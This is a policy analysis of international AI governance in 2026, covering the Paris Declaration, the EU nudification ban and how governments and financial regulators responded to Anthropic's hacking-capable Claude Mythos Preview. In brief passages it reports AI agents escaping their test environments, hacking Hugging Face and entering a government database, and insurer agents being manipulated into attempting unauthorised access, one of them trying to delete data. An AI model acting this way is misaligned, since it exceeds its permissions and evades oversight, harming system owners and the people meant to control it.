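On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), also called the Paris Call, contains the broadest promise so far to share AI warnings. Its signatories made three commitments.

The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They recognised that the International Network could help make results comparable.

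The second concerns responsibility. The signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. Policymakers recognised that laws need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They were more guarded about outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also acknowledged the danger that people will strip safeguards from open-weight models, but promised no specific remedy.

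The third commitment is to information sharing, reporting and early warning. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" and want to build them on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. Policymakers committed to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers. In weaker language, the signatories "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and other early signs of serious harm. They left open whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover.

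The declaration improves on the EU and Californian laws by including early signs, since those laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. It also covers warnings between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments. But it sets no deadline, names no contact points and lists no classes of incident.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada's version says the declaration was still open to new endorsements, so these three probably joined late, although the Dutch list gives 9 November as the signing date for every country. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President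 Macron of France* (2026) reports that the British prime minister joined the call that day but doesn't mention signing anything.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a story from the Spanish agency EFE, gave yet another number, counting eight countries at the meeting. Attending was not the same as signing, so this count need not match the number of signatories. The eight could be the first six signatories plus Britain and the United States, which both took part, but this is a guess.

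Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's list also includes Sakana AI, whose absence from the Dutch list could be due to a withdrawal, a correction or a clerical error. Canada also named four civil society supporters: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. The safest count is nine governments and nine companies, with Sakana AI uncertain.

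The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members and four of the International Network's ten members signed. Moonshot AI and Z.ai neither signed nor belong to the Forum. Alerts among the signatories would therefore leave out the governments of the two leading AI powers and the developers of the open-weight models that have most shortened the response window.

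The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced. In an earlier newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA argued that companies and governments end up abandoning, bypassing or ignoring voluntary AI principles. It would prefer an international agency that sets red lines and verifies compliance, using some of the methods of nuclear inspection.

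The criticism is fair for the declaration as a whole, but an alert system doesn't need everything the critics say the declaration lacks. Governments can warn each other without agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and several signatories have good reasons to want the warnings. They first need a list of contacts, a few classes of incident and a deadline. The critics will look right about the alert system too if the signatories haven't settled these by 2027, when Britain takes over the G20 presidency and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda.

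### How widely to share a warning

Warning more recipients lets more of them protect themselves, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred.

In October 2026, a leak disrupted the plan for fixing two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), but because of the leak, many people feared that attackers with AI would work faster than the defenders. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own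 sites.

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Early news of the flaws may have helped by making defenders hurry. The flaws may also have been harder to exploit than people feared, in which case some sites restricted access unnecessarily. The outcome doesn't mean that leaks are harmless, particularly since the Firefox experiment showed that AI can now turn a published fix into a working attack.

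PHP's maintainers had a fix to send out, but a flaw in an AI model may not have one. Participants in the *AI Summit Exercise*, a crisis exercise run by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, found that the usual methods of patching often don't work for AI models, partly because an update can disrupt the changes customers have made to their own versions. They considered alternatives such as putting stronger filters around the model or temporarily replacing it with another. An alert about a model therefore needs to include a stopgap like these, because otherwise it will mostly inform attackers.

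One compromise is to divide the warning. The few people who can write a fix receive the technical details, while a much larger group learns only that an urgent update will arrive on a certain day. This was easier when attackers could do little with a vague hint. Now even the name of the affected software may be enough for someone to start searching for the flaw with an AI model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been far more restrictive with weaknesses that their models found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They told the US government about the weaknesses. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). In a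 joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

Secrecy makes more sense for a cryptographic weakness than it did for PHP. Replacing a cryptographic method across banks, phones and government systems can take years, so publishing the details could expose everyone long before they could switch. But the rest of the world uses much of the same cryptography, and other governments can't start preparing for a weakness they don't know about. It also matters who is told first. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret that a public health agency wouldn't have for an outbreak.

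The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If so, secrecy protects people only until another laboratory finds the same weaknesses, and governments that weren't warned will have lost time they could have used to replace their systems.

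## Reaching agreement and putting rules into force

A warning helps only if somebody chooses a measure and puts it into effect. A single company or regulator can sometimes do that within days. Governments that want a common rule first have to agree on a text, and the best-known AI agreements took between five months and almost five years to adopt. Most then took many more months to have any effect.

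### How long the main agreements took

In the table, "first effect" means the first date on which someone had to act because of the agreement or could start using it. The second-to-last column gives the months from start to adoption, then from adoption to first effect.

| Instrument | Start | Adoption | First effect | Months | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | May 2023, G7 leaders open the Hiroshima process | October 2023 | February 2025, companies can report on how they follow it | 5 + 15 | None |
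| Seoul company commitments | November 2023, Bletchley summit | May 2024 | February 2025, deadline for publishing safety plans | 6 + 9 | None |
| OECD principles | April 2016, Japan's proposal | May 2019 | June 2019, G20 uses them for its own principles | 37 + 1 | None |
| OECD principles, revision | November 2022, release of ChatGPT | May 2024 | No deadline for members | 17 | None |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2019, feasibility committee | May 2024 | About three months after a fifth ratification | 56 + ratification | Binds states that ratify |
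| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021, Commission's proposal | June 2024 | February 2025 | 38 + 8 | Binding |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk duties | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 38 + 42 | Binding |
| UN panel and Dialogue | September 2024, promise in the Global Digital Compact | August 2025 | July 2026, first report and meeting | 11 + 10 | None |

Some starting points are a matter of judgement. The Seoul commitments and the OECD revision have no obvious first proposal, so the table counts the commitments from the previous summit and the revision from the release of ChatGPT, which prompted much of it.

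The two quickest texts came from small groups, and neither is binding. But non-binding texts aren't always quick. The OECD took more than three years to produce its original AI principles, when few governments felt any urgency about AI, and less than half as long to revise them after ChatGPT's release.

The UN's 193 members reached agreement in eleven months, which is fast for them, but they agreed on a panel and a meeting, neither of which can make rules. The Council of Europe convention, the only treaty in the table, lets states that ratify it choose how to apply its principles to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

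### What takes up the time

Reaching agreement takes time even before negotiations begin. The Council of Europe spent about two years studying whether a convention was feasible, and governments started negotiating the text only in 2022.

Bargaining is often the slowest stage. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, each settle on their own version of a proposal and then have to agree on a single text. New technology can arrive before they do. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and the final Act included a chapter on general-purpose models.

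Treaties then need ratification, which negotiators can't control because every national parliament has its own timetable. EU regulations skip this step.

Lawmakers usually add a final, deliberate delay by setting a later date for duties to apply, because companies need time to change their products and regulators need time to hire staff. The AI Act's high-risk duties also depend on technical standards that explain how to comply, and these came late. At a discussion in July 2026, when the Act was two years old, participants counted the approval of the first standard from the responsible European committee among that summer's "wins", according to a Brookings summary.

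Governments can sign soft law quickly because it avoids most of these steps. No parliament has to approve it, and a government that dislikes a clause can sign anyway and ignore it. But the slow steps are useful because they produce a law with a date attached, which gives companies a reason to hire people and change their procedures, and gives officials a reason to check compliance. The G7 agreed on its code in five months, then took another 15 to open the system through which companies report on it. An update to that system came out in May 2026, but Brookings notes that the texts G7 leaders adopted a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process.

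The Seoul commitments may do little to restrain the companies that signed them. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. One of them, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the open-weight model whose safeguards Anthropic found easy to bypass. The release may not have broken the promise, because each company sets its own thresholds.

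### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, caused global outrage by producing such images without the subjects' consent (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The EU banned nudification apps later that year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
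| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act |
| Early 2026 | Outrage over Grok's images |
| March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position on the package and adds a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | The EU announces a deal between Parliament and the Council |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force, three days after publication |
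| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

Counted from 1 January, the response took about eleven months. Noticing the problem and telling others took almost no time because the images were public. Lawmakers had agreed on the substance of the rules by 7 May. Formal adoption and publication took another 81 days, and companies then had 128 days to make their systems comply.

Eleven months is very quick for a binding EU rule, probably mainly because lawmakers didn't have to start a new bill. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus before the outrage began, and *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Parliament press release on its March position, shows members adding the ban to that proposal. Lawmakers also had a deadline, because the package postponed duties due to start on 2 August and would have been much less useful after that. The EU published the amendment nine days before that date,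 according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026).

Such speed depends on luck. If the outrage had come a year earlier or later, there might have been no suitable bill to attach the ban to, and new legislation can be slow. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) lists three kinds of conduct that the ban covers. Nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell a system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it from making such material. And "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system, may not use it for that purpose. The second rule is the broadest because it applies to general chatbots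 like Grok as well as to apps built for making nudes.

The ban still has a gap because the AI Act's definition of a deployer generally excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law would therefore mostly govern cases where someone makes fake nudes at home with an open-weight image model. The response window had also closed before lawmakers began, so they could only limit further damage.

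### One amendment, two directions

The Digital Omnibus added the ban and postponed much of the rest of the AI Act. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and the rules for those built into products by a year, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. It also gave companies whose systems were on the market by August 2026 until December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

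Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. By then, members who wanted the ban but not the delay had to accept both or neither. Of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, Arba Kokalari stressed the delay, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara stressed the ban, of which he was proud.

The official reason for the delay was to make sure that the necessary standards and support were in place. This is partly convincing, because companies can't easily comply with a duty when nobody has told them in detail what it requires, and few member states had named the authorities that would enforce it. But besides postponing the rules by 16 months, the delay rewarded companies that had waited over those that had prepared for August 2026, so more companies may wait next time.

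The postponed duties also have less to do with dangerous new capabilities than their name suggests. They mainly cover particular uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, education and border control. A separate part of the Act governs the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's powers over those models began on 2 August as planned. Rules requiring chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI also began that day as planned, according to the Commission.

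The two halves of the Omnibus moved at the same speed because they were one law, but they had very different support. One covered fake nudes of real people, which hardly anyone would publicly defend. The other covered high-risk duties, which impose costs on many businesses that the EU wanted to make more competitive. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the whole package as part of that push for competitiveness.

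### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

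The deadlines came later, on 3 December, when the White House said that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines fall 93 and 124 days after the signing. If METR's latest trend holds, the length of task that models can complete will roughly double between the signing and the second deadline.

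That is still far quicker than any agreement in the table above. A voluntary accord with dates is also better than one without. One government dealt with six companies, all of which had reasons to stay on good terms with it. Google and Meta signed this accord but not the Paris Declaration six weeks later, which suggests that companies care who is asking as well as what they are asked to do.

The order of the deadlines is odd, though, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. At first, the auditors will have no common criteria. This could work if they spend January helping to write the standards or getting to know the companies, but it would work badly if each auditor approved whatever its client already did.

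A commitment to have a safety team and an auditor also changes little at a company that already has both. The accord would change conduct if the January standards included a test that some company now fails, or if an auditor's finding could delay a release. The government could also make the accord binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering this when the companies signed.

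### Small groups and universal forums

Small groups tend to agree sooner, but they leave most countries out. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* cites a World Economic Forum figure of 118 countries that take part in no significant international AI governance initiative. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* reports that many of the governments that pushed for the UN Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, because only the UN gives every country a part in shaping the rules.

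The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that including everyone gives the UN its authority but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The AI summits fit this pattern loosely. CSIS counts 29 signatories for the Bletchley declaration and only 11 for Seoul's, mostly from the West. The 2025 Paris declaration had 61 but was very short.

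A group's ability to contain a dangerous model depends more on which countries belong to it than on how many. Brookings reports the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A group of just these two could therefore cover most frontier development, far more than a group of the other 191 UN members. Most of the small groups that exist include one of the two but not the other.

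The United States and China have both been recruiting partners. The United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories by June 2026. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish China's WAICO. People at the Brookings discussion thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and several also wondered what Pax Silica offered its members. Some worried that the two together would make governance look like a contest between two camps.

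### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, days after Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the leaders spent more than two hours with 11 company heads and that the dispute barely came up. Fear of Chinese competition united them. The main result was a plan to define standards for developers of frontier models. French president Emmanuel Macron said a few democracies would create a platform for this, and the G7 planned a ministers' meeting in September to shape it.

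The G7, the quickest and most like-minded group of governments, agreed to start working on standards three years after adopting a code of conduct for the same companies. Even within the group, people disagreed about who should write the standards. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, warned that American firms could make themselves "unassailable" abroad by owning them. While the G7 debated which "trusted partners" should have access to American models, China's top diplomat was calling for a global organisation for AI cooperation (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates*).

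The G7 got further on protecting children. Its leaders committed to age-appropriate AI systems and to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The chairs of the UN Dialogue also singled out child protection, and it was part of the EU ban. Governments with little else in common seem able to agree on this, probably because the harm is already visible and nobody wants to defend it.

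### The UN Dialogue

All 193 UN members could take part in the Geneva Dialogue of July 2026. Six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help with developing their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. For many countries, being left behind by AI is a more pressing problem than the risks of a model they can't afford to run.

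The chairs published an 18-page summary two months later. Their successors will work towards "common understandings" on priorities at the second session in May 2027, which will be 31 months after governments promised to create the Dialogue. The Dialogue has no mandate beyond that session. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) predicted trouble with funding, enforcement and the rivalry between the United States and China.

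That rivalry was already plain when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025. The United States alone pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, while China supported a global framework and sided with developing countries. In February 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In Geneva, the United States took part at working level and talked mainly about adoption and growth.

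China gives up little by supporting global governance as long as American opposition makes a binding agreement unlikely. It is hard to know what inspections Beijing would accept at its own laboratories.

### The Security Council

On 23 September 2026, France, which held the UN Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. As background, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

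The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for safeguards. The UN Security Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a binding resolution, responded very differently.

| Permanent member | Position |
|---|---|
| France | Countries should write rules together within the UN |
| United Kingdom | A single set of global standards, which it will pursue through the G20 in 2027 |
| China | More international cooperation, with equal weight on development and security |
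| United States | No pause, and no new structure for global governance |
| Russia | Each state decides on its own controls, and talks should be between governments and by consensus |

The American and British positions come from Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, and the others from Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Washington and Moscow both want controls to remain national, and either could block a binding rule. This matters more for such a rule than China's position, which may look closer to France's than to that of the United States.

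Several speakers proposed narrower measures. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify what models can do. The ban would be easier to achieve than the verification. A treaty has prohibited biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspection system, so another ban would add little without verification.

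### The United States and China

On 25 September, two days after the Security Council meeting, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had also discussed early warnings of potential threats before the summit. The two governments planned further talks on AI by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) notes that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

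The channel would link the two governments whose companies lead in AI, neither of which signed the Paris Declaration. Washington and Beijing recognised the need for official talks on AI in November 2023 and held the first round six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The agreement to create the channel came 34 months after that first step, a long time for an arrangement that involves only two parties and does not limit what either may build.

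PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) cites nuclear history as a reason for some hope. In 1953 Washington and Moscow seemed just as unlikely to let outsiders into their facilities, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency was operating by 1957, because both concluded that they were safer if each could see what the other was doing. The comparison shows that rivals can agree, but four years is about twelve times as long as GLM-5.3 took to follow Claude Mythos Preview.

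People at the Brookings discussion in July doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model. The two governments could use the September channel for that if they decide that a model's release can count as an incident before anyone has misused it.

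## How governments responded to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at breaking into software, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. That decision gave governments some time to respond before the ability spread. Finance officials in several countries were discussing the model within two weeks. But over the next seven months, governments publicly required very little of banks or developers. The main exception was an American order in June, which applied to two later models.

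### What Anthropic announced

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of "zero-days", flaws that a program's developers don't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that every major operating system and web browser had some. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

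Anthropic held the model back because attackers could use the same skill and because it didn't yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to match the skill soon. Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. It offered participating defenders up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

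Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. News reports often put the number of companies with access at about 40, which is a little low. All 11 launch partners are based in the United States, and JPMorgan was the only bank among them.

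Carvão (2026) pointed out the next day, in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, that companies had not usually released closed frontier models this way. Some people in the industry disliked it. Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, argued that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment." That is a reasonable rule for software, since outsiders who can inspect it can help fix it. It fits less well here, because giving everyone the model would also have given everyone a tool for attacking other people's software.

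### What the British institute found

On 13 April, Britain's AI Security Institute published the first independent check of Anthropic's claims, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Some of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test separate skills, but a real attack can involve dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI also ran "The Last Ones", its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus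 4.6, averaged 16.

With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures, and AISI's simulation had no active defenders to notice them. AISI also did not penalize the model for setting off alerts, and it had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a simulation involving industrial equipment, where it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems. But its results were still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with a larger budget might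 do better.

AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access, and keep thorough logs. These are conventional measures, and a bank could follow all of them without having the model.

### The responses in order

The day counts below start from Anthropic's announcement. The table includes two open-weight model releases because they help show how much time governments had.

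| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces the model and restricts access | Nothing of others |
| By 12 April | 0–5 | US Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair meet heads of large banks | Nothing known |
| 13 April | 6 | AISI publishes its tests | Nothing |
| 15 April | 8 | Financial Stability Board representatives discuss the model | Nothing |
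| 20 April | 13 | Australia's markets regulator says it is monitoring the model | No new duty |
| 1 June | 55 | The Board's plenary discusses frontier AI | Nothing |
| 10 June | 64 | The Board opens a consultation on 12 "sound practices" | Nothing |
| 12 June | 66 | US Commerce Department restricts two newer Anthropic models | Anthropic must cut off all foreign nationals |
| 1 July | 85 | Anthropic starts restoring access to both | Anthropic must meet negotiated conditions |
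| August | 116–146 | Z.ai releases the open-weight model GLM-5.3 | – |
| 28 August | 143 | The Board's chair writes to G20 finance ministers | Nothing |
| 6 October | 182 | Anthropic widens access for security professionals | Nothing |
| 15 October | 191 | The Board publishes the final sound practices | Nothing; they are voluntary |
| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot AI releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | – |
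| 16–17 November | 223–224 | The Board makes AI a priority for 2027 | Nothing |

The exact day of the American bank meeting is uncertain. *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times story in the Irish Times written the following week, dates it only to "last week". The Board's chair dated his letter 28 August, but the Board did not publish it until 31 August, day 146.

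### The first two weeks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the urgent meeting with bank chiefs. Most of those invited were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, according to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which already had access to the model, was the only head of a major bank who couldn't attend. The Treasury said it would lead further meetings.

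A week later, finance ministers and central bankers arrived in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Accounts differ on how much they talked about Mythos. The Financial Times story says concern over the model dominated the discussions, while Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) says the war in the Middle East dominated them, and that officials had far more questions than answers about the model.

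Either way, the subject was new to most of them. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In April, his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) listed three areas that needed closer monitoring: government bonds, asset prices and private credit. By 16 April he was warning publicly that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

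The FSB brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and is in contact with about 70 more. China is a member, so the FSB has a link to Beijing that the International Network of AI institutes lacks. But the FSB's decisions are not binding, as it states in its annual work programme (FSB, 2026).

FSB representatives discussed Mythos on Wednesday 15 April. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, told reporters that the FSB was gathering information from members and would share it with all of them, according to Claims Journal. He added that there was no immediate attack or crisis.

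Other authorities were mostly still working out what to do. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she didn't think a governance framework for such models existed. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said the authority's response was "a process that is starting". Two Bank of England groups, on AI and on financial-sector resilience, scheduled meetings. Australia's markets regulator said it expected the firms it licenses to "be on the front foot" in protecting customers, but gave them no specific instructions.

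These statements may understate what banks had to do, because cybersecurity rules already applied to many of them. Michaud said his authority had gained the power to supervise important technology suppliers to EU banks and had been hiring specialists. A regulator with such powers can respond to a new threat by asking harder questions under existing rules, and outsiders may never hear about it.

### Who had no access

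Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and BNY all discussed Mythos publicly in April, and at least three of them had access to the model. Most European regulators had not been able to test it, and some said they had not been kept informed. Executives at a large European bank and a European financial infrastructure company told the Financial Times that they hadn't tried it either. The bank executive said it was "too early to know" whether Anthropic's claims were true.

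Banks without access to Mythos Preview still benefited from Project Glasswing, because a fix for Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs it. But large banks also run a lot of software they wrote themselves, some of it decades old, and connect it in ways nobody else does. Apple or Microsoft wouldn't find the flaws in a German bank's payment system. Banks with access to Mythos Preview could search their own systems with it, while the rest had to use weaker tools.

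Britain's institute had tested the model by day 6, but at the end of May, more than seven weeks after the announcement, Bailey said that British banks had still not worked out access. He argued that banks were too interconnected for a purely national approach (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). The institute's access let the British government learn how dangerous the model was, but it did not give British banks a way to look for their own flaws.

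In a speech on 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that American banks of all sizes were also worried about access. Small American banks may well have had no better access than small European ones.

Access widened slowly. Broadridge, an American company that supplies technology to much of the financial industry, joined Project Glasswing in June. On 6 October, six months after the announcement, Anthropic opened a programme that let security teams apply for three levels of access. The programme also covered several newer models, and by the time it opened, anyone could already download GLM-5.3.

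### What the Financial Stability Board produced

The FSB had planned its 12 sound practices before Mythos appeared, although they look like a response to it. Its February work programme already listed a report on the use of AI by financial institutions, due in October. The FSB published a draft on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and delivered the final version on 15 October. Bowman said that members had worked on an "accelerated timeframe" because AI was changing so quickly. They may have drafted the report faster, but the FSB still delivered it in the month it had originally planned.

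The FSB said when it published the draft that the practices were not developed to address the recent risks from frontier models, though some of them would help. They mainly concern how a bank or insurer should manage the AI it uses itself, including who is responsible for it, how to test it and how much human oversight it needs. Only the last two deal mainly with hacking and dependence on outside suppliers. Under the eleventh, firms would include AI-related attacks in their security exercises and share relevant information.

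DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the report in which a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. After the consultation, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, and promised to keep the practices up to date.

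The practices are voluntary, but they could become more demanding over time. Linklaters, a law firm, expects that supervisors may use them to judge whether a firm meets its existing legal duties. A bank that ignored them could then eventually get into trouble with its supervisor. This would happen slowly and do little about a capability that was already spreading in August.

The FSB dealt with frontier models more directly in its meetings and letters. At the 1 June plenary in London, members named powerful new AI models and the war in the Middle East as two developments that had complicated the risks to finance. After the meeting, the FSB noted that patching was important but could add to the problems if firms rushed it or did it badly. A bank leaves a known flaw open for each week it spends carefully testing an update, but a rushed update could break its payment system and cause the kind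 of disruption it was meant to prevent.

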